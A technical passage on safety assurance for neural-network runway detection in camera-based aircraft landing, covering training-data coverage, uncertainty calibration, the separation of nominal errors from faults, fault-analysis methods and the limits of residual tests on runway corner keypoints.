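A detector trained only on runways inside the domain correctly detected 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in the band, and one trained on both groups detected 7,808. Better detection does not by itself make the system safer, because the second detector passes nearly all of these runways to the next stage, and the system then calculates positions with an error model that nobody has tested for such poses.

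### Why the limits do not determine the images

Specifying a pose and "good weather" leaves most of an image unspecified, including the condition of the paint, the tyre marks, the shadows and the colour of the surrounding ground. LARD 2.0 (Bougacha et al.) allows a direct test of how much this matters because it renders the same poses with five image sources. Three are virtual globes built from satellite pictures (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), and two are flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on the other four sources.

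Every variable in the table was within its limits, so the failure must come from something the table does not list, such as texture or lighting. The differences between two simulators may be larger than those between two real runways, and the results cannot be used to predict how a detector would perform at an unfamiliar airport. But they show that an image can meet every condition in the written domain and still fall outside the network's training distribution.

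The training set can also leave gaps in the variables that the domain does list. Bougacha and colleagues drew ten random poses per runway in each of the three segments and set aside about half of the airports for testing. With close to 980 runways, this gives about 4,900 training poses per segment. Six variables describe a pose: distance, two path angles and three attitude angles. Dividing each range into four bands produces 4,096 combinations, which have on average 1.2 training poses each, and about 30% have none. Even these bands are coarse, with each band of roll in the farthest segment spanning 15°. Rendering each pose with five sources varies the appearance but adds no new poses.

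A network trained on the training half of LARD 2.0 learns from only about 490 different runways, although the images number tens of thousands. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, images of the same runway are so alike that splitting them at random between training and validation would leak information from one to the other. LARD 2.0 avoids this by putting all images of an airport in the same set.

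Cleaning the data can remove difficult cases that belong in the domain. Of nearly 150,000 planned images, about 110,000 remained. Bougacha and colleagues discarded some because the camera was inside a hill, which is clearly right. They also discarded images with badly degraded or missing markings. These are usually defects in the satellite picture, but worn paint on a real runway can look much the same, and the written domain sets no limit on paint wear.

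The sampling also affects any average calculated from the dataset. Within each range all values are equally likely, so in the farthest segment a roll of 28° is as common as level flight. Real approaches mostly stay near the middle of the ranges. The error rate over such a sample can therefore be higher or lower than the error rate per approach. The LARD 2.0 generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which would be a better basis for a nominal error model.

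### A bell curve for every corner

In the usual nominal model, the pixel error of each corner follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the network predicts its width for every image. Valentin and colleagues train the network to do this with a penalty that, for one pixel coordinate, amounts to

penalty = e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

where e is the actual error and σ the predicted standard deviation. The first term is large when the network makes a big error but predicts a small one. The second discourages it from predicting a large σ everywhere. On average, the penalty is smallest when σ matches the typical size of the error.

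Their main argument for the bell curve is that corner errors combine many small independent effects, such as camera noise, the pixel grid and lighting variations, and sums of such effects tend towards this shape. The argument works for small disturbances of similar size, but does not cover an image in which one cause dominates.

A network is calibrated if its errors are as large and as frequent as it predicts. To test this, researchers compare predictions with known corner positions on images kept out of training. If the network is calibrated, the true coordinate should be within one σ of the prediction in 68% of cases and within two σ in 95%, and similarly at every other level. The predictions should also be sharp, meaning that σ is small, because a network that always predicted the same large σ could pass the calibration test and still be useless for navigation.

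Valentin and colleagues carried out this test on 1,261 validation images from the first LARD dataset. The network had a mean error of 0.80 pixels and typically predicted a σ of about one pixel. Its calibration curve was close to ideal but showed slight overconfidence. They suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

A 20% error in σ matters much more in the tails of the bell curve than in the middle. Suppose designers set a bound at 5.3 predicted standard deviations so that noise exceeds it once in ten million cases. If the real spread is 20% larger, the bound is only 4.4 real standard deviations away, and noise exceeds it about nine times in a million, or 90 times as often. Correcting σ raises the protection level of Bruvik and colleagues by 20% as well, because that level is proportional to the pixel noise.

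Valentin and colleagues prefer a σ that is slightly too large to one that is too small, because they believe this keeps the residual test sensitive. Their account of the test implies that a larger σ makes it less sensitive, since the same misfit then looks less significant. A better reason to prefer a larger σ is that it raises the protection level.

Valentin and colleagues divided their images at random, so the same runway can appear in both training and validation. The network may therefore be less well calibrated at an airport it has never seen. The sample is also far too small to test the tails of the error distribution. With four corners per image and two coordinates per corner, 1,261 images provide about 10,000 errors, which would almost certainly not include an event with a probability of one in ten million.

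The later results in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* come from more than a million real images, taken by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night. The networks belong to the YOLO-Pose family, which finds objects and their keypoints in a single pass. The Airbus-led team left a trained network unchanged, added a small extension that predicts an error ellipse for each corner, and then rescaled the ellipses using a separate set of images. They checked how often the true corner fell inside its ellipse, and sorted the predictions by σ, the predicted spread, to see whether errors grew with it. The Gaussian error model performed well on both checks for the runway images.

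It performed less well on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs in which the keypoints are human joints. Large errors were more frequent there than a bell curve would produce, and a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted better. The team attributes the better fit on runways to their simpler geometry and fewer hidden keypoints. However, both uses share one likely cause of heavy tails. The usual training method for these networks gives almost no weight to very large errors, so it does little to remove them.

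A Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The limits that contain 95% of the bell curve contain 94.7% of the Student-t distribution, a difference that a calibration plot would hardly show. Beyond 5.3 standard deviations, however, the Student-t probability is about 1.4 in ten thousand, compared with one in ten million for the bell curve. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* tests coverage only up to the 99% level. It also compares the sorted errors with the theoretical distribution up to the largest ones, but even a million images cannot confirm a tail probability of one in ten million.

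The tests also exclude gross errors by including only detections that match the true runway reasonably well, because otherwise there is no meaningful corner error to measure. This is a sensible way to test the predicted spread, but it means the nominal model applies only when the detection is roughly correct. The threat model still has to cover everything that the matching step removes.

The integrity claim depends on a calibrated position, but the team found that the position was less well calibrated than the corners. They attribute this to the conversion from pixels to metres. The conversion uses a linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate when the runway is small in the image, and it assumes the camera's optical constants and mounting are known exactly. Better predictions of the corner error cannot remove either problem.

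### Noise, bias and an image with haze

Thys and colleagues distinguish nominal errors from faults by cause. They count photometric noise, which includes the effects of blur, overexposure, reflections and atmospheric disturbances, as nominal. They treat even an extremely large error of this kind as rare but normal performance in the tail of a bell curve. They classify biases, or systematic shifts, as faults and name two sources: the system selects a feature that does not belong to the intended runway, or it matches a feature to the wrong ground coordinates.

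The classification determines which part of the risk budget must cover an error. Thys and colleagues allocate 0.4 in ten million to noise, out of a total of 2 in ten million per approach. That should leave 1.6 in ten million for faults, but their article gives a figure ten times smaller, which is inconsistent with the total. They assume that a vision fault occurs on 1.6 approaches in ten thousand, so with the corrected figure the monitor can miss at most one fault in a thousand.

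Haze does not fit this division. On a hazy approach, the far end of the runway may fade into the background. The network could still find the correct corners and match them to the correct coordinates, but its estimates would scatter more and consistently place the far corners too close to the near ones. This counts as noise because its cause is an atmospheric disturbance, yet part of the error is a bias that comes from neither of the two listed sources. Bruvik and colleagues define a fault as a departure from the predicted bell curve, so the same shift would be a fault under their definition.

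As an invented example, suppose the height error has a standard deviation of 1.5 m in clear air, and haze increases this to 1.8 m and also shifts the estimate by 3 m. If the network correctly predicts the wider spread, the noise term of the protection level is 5.33 × 1.8, or about 9.6 m, just within an alert limit of 10 m. Because of the shift, the actual error exceeds this bound about once in 8,000 cases instead of once in ten million. The fault term would add some margin, but designers calculate it for a fault in one corner, and haze can shift several corners together.

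A larger σ of about 2.3 m could cover the shift in a single image, but it would give a bound of 12.4 m and make the system unavailable in haze. This is safe as long as the system treats each image separately. However, Thys and colleagues combine measurements over time in a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements, and averaging reduces independent noise but not a constant shift. After a simple average of 36 images, or six seconds of video at Daedalean's frame rate, the calculated standard deviation would fall from 2.3 to 0.39 m and the bound to 2.1 m. The estimate would still be 3 m off, so the protection level would be too small almost all the time.

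For a related reason, the system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* avoids smoothing within the vision stage. The navigation filter that receives its positions assumes that their errors are independent from one moment to the next. But processing images one at a time does not make the position errors independent if the same haze is in every image.

Satellite navigation has a third category, nominal bias, that suits this case better. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), on integrity monitoring for satellite receivers, includes this bias in its error model, separate from the fault modes. A nominal bias is a limited shift that may be present even when nothing is faulty, and designers add it to the bound in full. For the hazy image, the bound would be 9.6 + 3, or 12.6 m. After averaging 36 images, it would be 1.6 + 3, or 4.6 m, which still covers the shift. The 3 m is difficult to justify, however.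 Thys and colleagues note that existing models of nominal visual error apply only to specific scenarios and do not yet meet the integrity requirements of civil aviation.

The cause of an error is therefore a poor basis for separating nominal conditions from the threat model. Haze can be nominal where evidence supports both a spread for the errors and a limit on their shift. Hazy images belong in the threat model when the shift has no known limit or the network does not account for the greater spread, even if haze is common and every component works as built.

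### The cost of a wide or narrow definition

In the same example, a narrow definition that excludes haze needs a bound of only 8.0 m in clear air. A wide definition that applies one bound to all permitted conditions needs 12.6 m for single images, which exceeds the alert limit even on a clear day. GBAS has the same problem in Brazil on quiet nights. If the bound varies with the image, a wide definition needs 8.0 m in clear air and 12.6 m only in haze, so the system withdraws only when it has to. This requires the predicted spread to respond reliably to poor visibility, but the Airbus-led team found that it did not do so consistently on foggy approaches at Charlotte.

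A wide definition of nominal conditions can also hide overconfidence, because good calibration on average can mask poor calibration in one condition. Suppose that 95% of validation images are clear, with a corner error standard deviation of one pixel, and 5% are hazy, with a standard deviation of three pixels, while the network predicts one pixel for all of them. Increasing every predicted σ by 18% makes the average variance correct. The true coordinate is then within the predicted 95% range in about 96% of images, so the network appears well calibrated. In haze, however, a bound set at 5.3 predicted standard deviations is only 2.1 actual standard deviations, and the error exceeds it in about one image in 28. An integrity claim must also hold on hazy approaches, so designers need labelled images from each condition to test calibration separately.

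Under the narrow definition, haze is outside the domain, but it still occurs, so either the crew or the system has to recognize it. Suppose that haze severe enough to cause a hazardous error occurs on one approach in 100. To stay within the fault budget of 1.6 in ten million, the system could miss it on only 1.6 of every 100,000 such approaches. That is about 60 times stricter than the one miss in a thousand that follows from the assumptions of Thys and colleagues. Their allowance for weather covers only approaches on which the camera measures nothing, so it leaves out the dangerous case, in which the network still finds four corners despite the haze.

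The narrow definition is currently easier to defend because most published calibration results come from conditions close to those of the training images. However, it is defensible only if the designers list haze and every other condition they exclude as possible faults.

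## Turning causes of error into a list of fault modes

A list of threats can easily mix causes of error, such as fog and unfamiliar markings, with effects on the measurement, such as missing the runway or locking onto the wrong one. The causes exist in the scene whether or not a camera is present.

One cause can have several effects. Fog can hide the whole runway, only its far end, or the intended runway while the brighter lights of a neighbouring one still show. Different causes can also produce the same effect, as when the system misses a runway because of fog, worn paint or a crashed processor. If designers put fog and missed runways on the same list and give each a probability, they count some foggy approaches twice. Because fog is already on the list, they may also never ask how far it can shift a detected runway corner.

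### What each analysis needs

An integrity calculation needs each cause of error, such as fog, expressed as an effect on the measurements. In the protection level of Bruvik and colleagues, a fault is a shift in the pixel coordinates of particular keypoints, and the factor g converts the resulting misfit into position error. Designers can therefore calculate g for a shift of the two far corners, whatever caused it, but not for fog itself. If two causes move the same corners in the same way, they belong to a single fault mode and the designers combine their probabilities.

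A safety analysis needs causes as well as effects because it must also decide what the design, tests and operating rules have to prevent. Engineers cannot make a shift of the far corners less likely without knowing what causes it. The cause also determines which measurements fail together. For example, a second camera does not help when fog obscures the view of both cameras.

Sometimes the cause of an error is easier to detect than its effect. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* gives the example of an overexposed sky behind a treetop, which moves two corner features in a similar way. Comparing the features reveals little because they still look normal and their errors are correlated, but a simple test of overall image brightness detects the change in exposure.

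### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, analysts start with one dangerous event and ask what could cause it, then ask the same about each cause. They join the causes with OR if any one is sufficient and with AND if all have to occur together.

*The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén) applies this to an imaginary landing aid called Smart Eye, whose neural networks find runway lights, surfaces and markings in poor visibility. It first rates each failure by its effect. Finding nothing by the decision height is minor, because the pilot goes around. Losing the reference objects below that height is major, and losing them below 100 feet is hazardous. Matching a detected object to the wrong reference object is catastrophic, because the pilot cannot notice the error and will follow the guidance. The permitted probability falls from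 one in a thousand per flight hour for the minor failure to one in a billion for the catastrophic one.

In their tree, wrong guidance occurs only if the network side produces a wrong object and the stored data about the real objects are also corrupt or out of date. Comparing the two should catch either error alone. However, Smart Eye can make this comparison only because it already has the aircraft's position, altitude and attitude, from which it calculates where a detected object is. A camera system that itself supplies the position has no such check unless another sensor provides one. Without that check, a network error alone could mislead the crew, and the AND in the tree would be wrong.

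Only the logic of the trees is useful, because Forsberg and colleagues invented the failure rates in the tree for lost guidance and gave none in the tree for wrong guidance.

The tree of Thys and colleagues leaves equipment faults to certification and environmental faults to the navigation monitor, but errors in feature detection appear in both branches. If an intact network puts a corner in the wrong place, the manufacturer and the monitor's designers could therefore each leave the error to the other. Assigning every wrong output of an intact network to the environment branch is safer, because the monitor must then handle it or the designers must count it as unmonitored risk.

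### Failure analysis stage by stage

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component can fail and what happens downstream. For a vision system, the analysis should cover every stage because faults can arise at any of them and propagate, as García Crespillo, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility*. Their design for air-taxi landing sites allocates part of the integrity budget to each processing block.

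Such an analysis produces a fairly short list for the network that locates the runway corners in the cropped image. The network can output no corners, put one or more in the wrong place, or output them in the wrong order. It can report too small an uncertainty, or the software can pass on an old result as new. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, mention false negatives and false positives as known limitations of learned classifiers. The equivalent of a false positive at this stage is a confident position for a corner that is hidden or outside the crop.

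This analysis easily misses a fault that crosses stages. If the first network crops the image around the wrong runway, the keypoint network may still find all four of that runway's corners accurately. The error appears only when the solver pairs these corners with the coordinates of the intended runway.

### Guide words and CV-HAZOP

The process industries developed HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) in the 1970s. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) explains that HAZOP examines deviations in the main parameters of a process, whereas FMEA examines failures of components. Analysts combine each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" and discuss what each combination could mean.

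In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision. They preferred it to FMEA and fault trees because it can be used when little is known about a system, and because the guide words prompt ideas. Their model follows information from the light source, through the air and off the objects, into the lens, the electronics and the algorithm. They described seven locations along this path with 52 parameters, and pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked on each location. After a year they had 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

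Applied to the corner positions that the keypoint network outputs, some of these guide words suggest the following:

| Guide word | Possible meaning |
|---|---|
| No | The network outputs no corners |
| Part of | A crest hides the far end, and the network takes the crest for the end of the runway |
| As well as | The crop contains a second set of edges, and the network takes corners from both |
| Reverse | The network confuses the near and far ends |
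| Where else | The corners belong to a taxiway |
| Spatial periodic | The network mistakes one stripe of the threshold marking for the runway edge |
| Late | The corners are correct for an earlier image |

The published list already contains a general version of the wrong-runway fault. When objects of the same kind form a regular pattern, the algorithm may confuse individual objects, as it might with parallel runways. The list also has entries for the algorithm itself, which an annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* reproduces. One covers training that stops too early, which makes the algorithm more likely to misinterpret situations it has not learned. Another covers two instances of a process that produce the same result, as copies of one network could, which leads the system to overestimate its certainty.

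Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and marked where those hazards occurred in three public datasets. Across six algorithms, the share of wrong pixels in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the whole image. The hazards the experts recognized therefore did make the task harder for the algorithms, but the test could not reveal hazards missing from the list. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that the list has over 1,000 entries, so the original was incomplete.

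The result also depends heavily on who takes part. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* points out that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that using too many or too few can make the results questionable.

At the keypoint stage, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it finds readily | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
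| Fault tree | Combinations, such as a misplaced corner and a check that fails to catch it | Failures that nobody has yet thought of |
| Stage-by-stage analysis | Wrong order, wrong uncertainty, old results | Correct corners of the wrong runway |
| Guide words | Unusual scenes, such as a hidden far end or edges from two runways | The size of the error and which combinations are dangerous |

Guide words are the best starting point for a learned detector, because the main danger is a situation that nobody has considered. But 947 entries are far too many for an integrity calculation, and most are causes rather than effects. The stage-by-stage analysis can reduce them to a few effects on the corners, and a fault tree can then show which of these get past the checks.

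### Wrong feature, wrong association and wrong solution

Thys and colleagues name two sources of bias: a landmark outside the intended runway (wrong feature) and a landmark paired with the wrong ground coordinates (wrong association). Read literally, these definitions leave out the simplest fault, in which the network shifts a corner of the correct runway several pixels along the runway's edge.

*Integrity of Visual Navigation* has a broader scheme, which sorts errors by the stage at which they arise:

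- Errors in the image itself include overexposure and motion blur. Thys and colleagues count both as ordinary noise.
- Errors in feature location are wrong pixel coordinates, often with a systematic shift.
- Association errors pair features with the wrong points on the ground.
- Errors in the pose calculation can occur even if everything before it was correct.

Location errors and association errors need different mathematics. A location error can be described the way engineers describe faults in satellite navigation, as a bias added to one or more measurements. If each of four corners is either biased or not, there are 2⁴, or 16, possibilities, one of which is fault-free. An association error instead pairs corners with the wrong ground points. Four corners can be paired with four ground points in 24 ways, 23 of them wrong. Most wrong pairings distort the shape so much that a residual test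 should detect them. But a runway is a rectangle, so exchanging every corner with the one diagonally opposite gives a perfect fit for an aircraft approaching from the other end, which the residual test cannot detect. With a 3 km runway and an aircraft 3 km before the threshold, the position error would be about 9 km. A compass can detect this error because the computed heading would be reversed.

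A wrong-runway lock needs its own entry in the threat model. The detected corners belong to another runway or a taxiway, so the fault is not a reordering of the intended runway's corners. Designers can describe it as an association error only if they add the corners of every nearby runway and taxiway to the set of ground points. Treating it as a bias requires moving all four corners together, which a method limited to one faulty corner does not cover.

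Faults in the pose calculation do not affect the corners. The solver can converge to a wrong pose if its starting guess is poor. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* shows this in a simulation with five noise-free, correctly associated points. The residuals of such a solution can be almost as small as those of the correct one. A threat model that describes every fault as a shift of keypoints would omit this one.

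### A template for each entry

Each entry in the threat model should describe one effect and the causes that can trigger it. The seven fields below contain the information required for the integrity calculation and the safety analysis. The example continues the haze case and uses an invented bound.

| Field | What to record | Example: far end placed too near |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The conditions that can cause the effect | Haze hides the last part of the runway |
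| Effect on the keypoints | Which way they move, or "none" if the fault arises later | The far corners move towards the near ones along the runway edges |
| Parameters and bounds | The numbers that describe the size of the effect, with their limits | Hidden length, from 0 to 500 m |
| Keypoints affected together | Every keypoint that the same cause moves | Both far corners |
| Duration | How long the effect lasts and whether successive images share it | Many seconds, with a similar error in each image |
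| Detectability | Which checks could notice the effect or its cause | Poor with a residual test, possibly better with a test of image contrast |
| Basis for the probability | The evidence for how often it happens | Visibility records for haze, and flights with an independent position for the network's response to it |

The field listing which keypoints a fault affects together strongly affects the result. Take a runway 3,000 m long and 45 m wide, seen from 3 km before the threshold on a 3° path by a camera like the simulated one in LARD 2.0. If haze hides the last 500 m, the far corners move down by about 2.3 pixels in the image. A least-squares solver with all six pose values unknown then puts the aircraft about 18 m too low, well outside a 10 m alert limit. Yet every corner is within 0.3 pixels of where that pose would place it. The network of Valentin and colleagues typically predicted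 an uncertainty of about one pixel, so a residual test would not detect the fault.

If only one far corner moved by the same amount, the overall misfit would be about three and a half times as large. The fault is harder to detect when it affects two corners because together they still look like the end of a runway. Bruvik and colleagues' method can monitor only one corner at a time in this setting, so designers would have to count the two-corner fault as unmonitored risk.

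If 250 m of runway is hidden instead of 500 m, the height error is about 9 m, just within the alert limit. The designers therefore need evidence that bounds how much of the runway can disappear without the network or another check reacting.

### How the template compares with the GBAS model

The GBAS ionospheric model is essentially one thoroughly researched entry of this kind. Its trigger is a storm or plasma bubble, its effect is a range error, and its bounds come from recorded events. A camera threat model needs many entries, and few can be researched as thoroughly.

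| Question | GBAS ionospheric model | Camera threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the threat have a physical form? | Yes, a moving front | Only for some faults |
| Does it have few parameters? | Yes, the front's slope, width, speed and total difference in delay | Yes for shifts of four corners, no for the scenes that cause them |
| Is there an archive of events? | Yes, from public receiver networks | Nothing comparable |
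| Can designers search for the worst case? | Yes, by simulation | Yes for corner shifts within set bounds, no for images |
| Can new software change the threat? | No, storms stay the same | Yes |

Some camera faults have a clearer physical form than an ionospheric front. An airport has a finite set of runways and taxiways with surveyed positions, so designers can calculate the position error from locking onto each one. Haze hides the runway starting at the far end, which is why one parameter was enough in the example. But no physical law describes where a network will put a corner in an image unlike those it was trained on. The wedge model of an ionospheric front simplifies a real physical structure, whereas a similar formula for these errors would only describe the cases already collected.

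Describing faults by their effects keeps the number of parameters manageable. Zendel and colleagues calculate that there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ possible greyscale images of 640 × 480 pixels, too many to search for the worst one. Four corners have only eight coordinates. If each coordinate can shift by up to 5 pixels in either direction, in one-pixel steps, there are about 214 million combinations, which a computer can check exhaustively. This finds the worst case among those shifts, but it cannot show that 5 pixels is the right limit.

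For GBAS, the limit came from the archive. Engineers could build a similar archive of camera images, but they would need an independent measurement of the aircraft's position for the images to know where the corners should have been.

GBAS designers also avoided having to estimate the probability of a front by assuming that the worst one is always present. In the haze example, the same assumption would mean that haze always hides the last 500 m of runway, and the resulting 18 m error would rule out the system even on clear days. A camera system therefore has to rely on detecting the cause or on evidence that the fault is rare.

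The most important difference is that retraining the network in a camera system can change the threat itself, whereas a new version of the GBAS station software may detect a front better or worse but does not change the front. García Crespillo and colleagues note that the frequency and size of visual faults depend heavily on the algorithm, as well as on the scene and the sensors. Retraining does not affect how often haze occurs at an airport or the position error that a given corner shift causes. It may change the bounds on the shift, which corners move together and the probability of an error in haze, so designers have to establish these again.

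The same applies when engineers simplify a trained network to fit the onboard computer. Forsberg and colleagues warn that the network's properties must still hold after this step, which can involve removing connections or reducing numerical precision.

An archive should contain the original images as well as a list of past failures, so that engineers can run a new network on old images, much as Jung and Lee reprocessed old receiver data with new software. Engineers can learn little about the new network from a list of the old one's failures, because the new network may handle those images correctly and fail on others.

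### Deliberate interference as a question of scope

Designers also have to decide whether the threat model covers people who try to mislead the system. An attack could affect the corners in the same way as natural causes, so the bounds and the residual test may still be useful. The probabilities are not useful for attacks because, although records can show how often haze occurs, an attacker can choose the time, the place and the most damaging case, and can cause several supposedly independent failures at once.

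Designers can reasonably leave deliberate interference to a separate security assessment, as long as they state this in the threat model and name who is responsible for it. The integrity risk then applies only to approaches without interference. If they include interference, they should assume it is present wherever security measures do not prevent it, just as GBAS designers assume the worst ionospheric front is present. They should not assign it a rate based on the small number of reported cases.

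## Missed runways and misplaced runway corners

The first two stages of a camera system, which find the runway and then its corners, can fail in four ways. The detector may find no runway, or it may draw its box around something else, such as a road. The box may be on the runway but cut off part of it. Even when the box is correct, the keypoint network may place a corner on the wrong feature.

| Effect | What the next stage receives | What it costs |
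|---|---|---|
| No detection | Nothing | Continuity, or availability earlier in the approach |
| Detection on something else | A crop without the runway | Integrity, unless a check rejects it |
| Box cuts off part of the runway | A crop with one or more corners missing | Continuity if the solver fails, integrity if the network invents a corner |
| Keypoint on the wrong feature | Four corners, at least one of them wrong | Integrity, unless a check rejects it |

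Any fault that a check rejects becomes a lost output.

### From one stage to the next

A missed runway does the least harm. The later stages receive no input, so the system has no new position until the next detection. At six images a second, a gap of one image hardly matters if the navigation filter can continue from earlier positions.

Mistaking something else for the runway is more dangerous than missing the runway. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a highway for a runway. They argue that a detector should produce as few false detections as possible while it is searching for the runway. Once the runway is in sight and the task is to spot debris or vehicles on it, missed objects matter more, so they suggest loading a differently trained network for that task.

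A false detection does more harm if the system keeps only the most confident candidate, as Theau and Ducoffe's does. If the network gives a road a confidence of 0.6 and the runway 0.5, the system discards the correct box and pairs the road's "corners" with the runway's surveyed coordinates. The solver cannot detect that they come from a road.

Detectors often predict boxes that cut off part of the runway, but the usual scores don't show this. They measure overlap, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box can overlap the true one by 90% and still miss a corner. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) scored two detectors on the first LARD dataset with and without the extra condition that the box contain the whole runway. They used average precision,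 which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of runways found.

| Detector | Overlap only | Whole runway inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.88% | 0.77% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.13% | 1.31% |

The collapse in the score exaggerates the failure, because an incomplete box counts against the detector twice, as a false detection and as a missed runway. The score is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the share of complete boxes, which implies that about 9 to 11% of the boxes contained the whole runway. If each side of a box were equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the true edge, the share would be 6%. The detectors were therefore accurate, but nobody had trained them to leave a margin around the runway.

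Zouzou and colleagues add the margin with conformal prediction, which enlarges each box by an amount derived from the errors on a separate set of labelled images. They aimed for complete boxes in at least 70% of cases and achieved 74 to 77%, with sides 11 to 16% longer on average. A safety case would need a far higher share, and the method needs more data as the target rises. Because it divides the permitted failures among the four sides, limiting incomplete boxes to one in 1,000 requires about 4,000 labelled runways, more than the 2,315 images in their test set. The guarantee holds only if the conditions in flight match those of the labelled images.

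A simpler remedy is a generous fixed margin. Daedalean's threefold enlargement lengthens each side by at least 73%, even if "three times" refers to the area, and so adds far more room than the conformal margins. However, it reduces the runway's resolution, because the runway then fills at most 74 of the 128 pixels across the crop.

The effect of a missing corner depends on the keypoint network. The network that Valentin and colleagues built lays a coarse grid over the crop and scores each cell for each corner. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs the weighted average of the cell positions. This gives precise positions from a coarse grid, but the average always exists and always lies inside the crop. If a truncated box leaves the true corner outside the crop, the network therefore outputs a wrong position for it. The average can also be wrong when the corner is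 inside the crop. If the weights split evenly between the true corner and a similar feature 20 pixels away, the output lies halfway between them, 10 pixels from each.

### The residual test step by step

The residual test is the main defence against a misplaced corner. In the version of Valentin and colleagues it runs on every image:

1. The network outputs the pixel position of each corner and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate.
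2. The solver finds the pose that fits these positions best, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. The software uses this pose to calculate where the surveyed corners should appear in the image.
4. It subtracts the calculated positions from the detected ones, divides each difference by its σ, squares the results and adds them up.
5. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert and rejects the whole set of corners.

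The paper's algorithm listing appears to reverse the last step. It rejects an image when the probability density of the sum is high, but a high density indicates a good fit. The paper's text describes the rule as given here.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operation can tolerate. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the sum has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because there are eight measurements and six unknowns. The probability that it exceeds a threshold T without any fault is then e^(−T/2). Bruvik and colleagues allow one false alarm in 100,000 images in their simulation, which gives a T of 23. With a σ of one pixel everywhere, the combined misfit has to exceed √23, or 4.8 pixels, to trigger an alarm.

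A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 per image is too high for Category I. The last 15 seconds contain 90 images at Daedalean's frame rate, so if a single alarm withdraws the guidance and the errors are independent, a false alarm interrupts about one approach in 1,100, compared with the limit of one in 10,000 mentioned earlier. Meeting that limit only requires raising the threshold from 4.8 to 5.2 pixels. Overconfidence is a greater problem. If the real errors are 20% larger than the network predicts, the 5.2-pixel threshold still produces a false alarm on about one approach in 150.

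### Why four corners allow only one fault

Bruvik and colleagues state a condition for which faults the test can check: the unfaulted keypoints must be enough to fix the pose on their own. Suppose there are n keypoints, s of them faulty, and m unknowns. A faulty keypoint can be anywhere, so its two coordinates say nothing about the pose. The others supply 2(n − s) measurements, and the condition is

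2(n − s) ≥ m, or s ≤ n − m/2

With four corners and six unknowns, s can be at most one. If one corner is faulty, the other three supply six measurements, which narrow the pose to a few separate possibilities. Each possible pose determines where the fourth corner should be, so a misplaced one leaves a misfit. If two corners are faulty, the two good ones supply only four measurements. A continuous range of poses fits the good corners exactly, and for every pose in that range, the two faulty corners can be placed so that all four fit perfectly.

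| Keypoints | Unknowns | Faulty keypoints the test can check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, with attitude from other sensors | 2 |

If one corner is hidden, or if the software discards it as too uncertain, the remaining three always fit perfectly (first row). The system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* prunes uncertain keypoints, which is sensible for accuracy. But with only four corners to start with, discarding one removes the whole check, so a residual of zero must count as "not tested" rather than "passed".

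For the same reason, the system cannot identify which corner is wrong when it has only four. Any three of them fit perfectly, even if one is faulty, so the system can only reject the entire image. Bruvik and colleagues leave excluding individual keypoints to future work.

Airliners carry inertial sensors that measure attitude, which may make the gain in the last row of the table easy to obtain. The attitude needs its own integrity claim, though, because an error in it causes an error in the position.

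More features would also help, particularly close to the runway, where corners leave the image. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that solvers using only keypoints then lose redundancy or fail. It proposes a network that detects runway lines as well as boxes, because a line can remain visible when its end does not. It does not test how this affects the estimated aircraft position. A line would also add little to the check if the same error displaced both the line and the corner at its end.

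### The far end placed 184 m too near

Valentin and colleagues tested whether the residual test can detect a misplaced runway end. In one image, their network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m closer than it was. They simulated this error in every image in their LARD validation set by keeping the network's predictions and shifting the known ground points by 184 m. They then compared the sums of squared residuals with those from the unaltered cases.

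The unaltered sums closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve, and the faulty ones were clearly separate. The text mentions only shifted "correspondence points", but the figure caption specifies a mispredicted far threshold. The caption must be right, because moving all four points equally would have moved the computed aircraft position by 184 m without leaving any misfit.

The faults were injected and were all of the same kind and size, so the experiment cannot show how often the network misplaces the far end, or whether its natural errors are as easy to detect. The crops were also chosen around the true runway to include all of it, which ruled out missed runways, false detections and truncated boxes.

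The fault moves two corners, one more than the counting condition allows. That condition concerns the worst possible fault, and many two-corner faults, including this one, still leave a misfit. Placing the far end too near moves its corners down the image and slightly apart, since a nearer runway end looks wider. The solver can completely absorb the downward movement by lowering its estimate of the aircraft's height and changing its estimate of the pitch, so only the widening leaves a misfit. If the network moved the far corners down without moving them apart, the fit would be perfect but the estimated height would be wrong.

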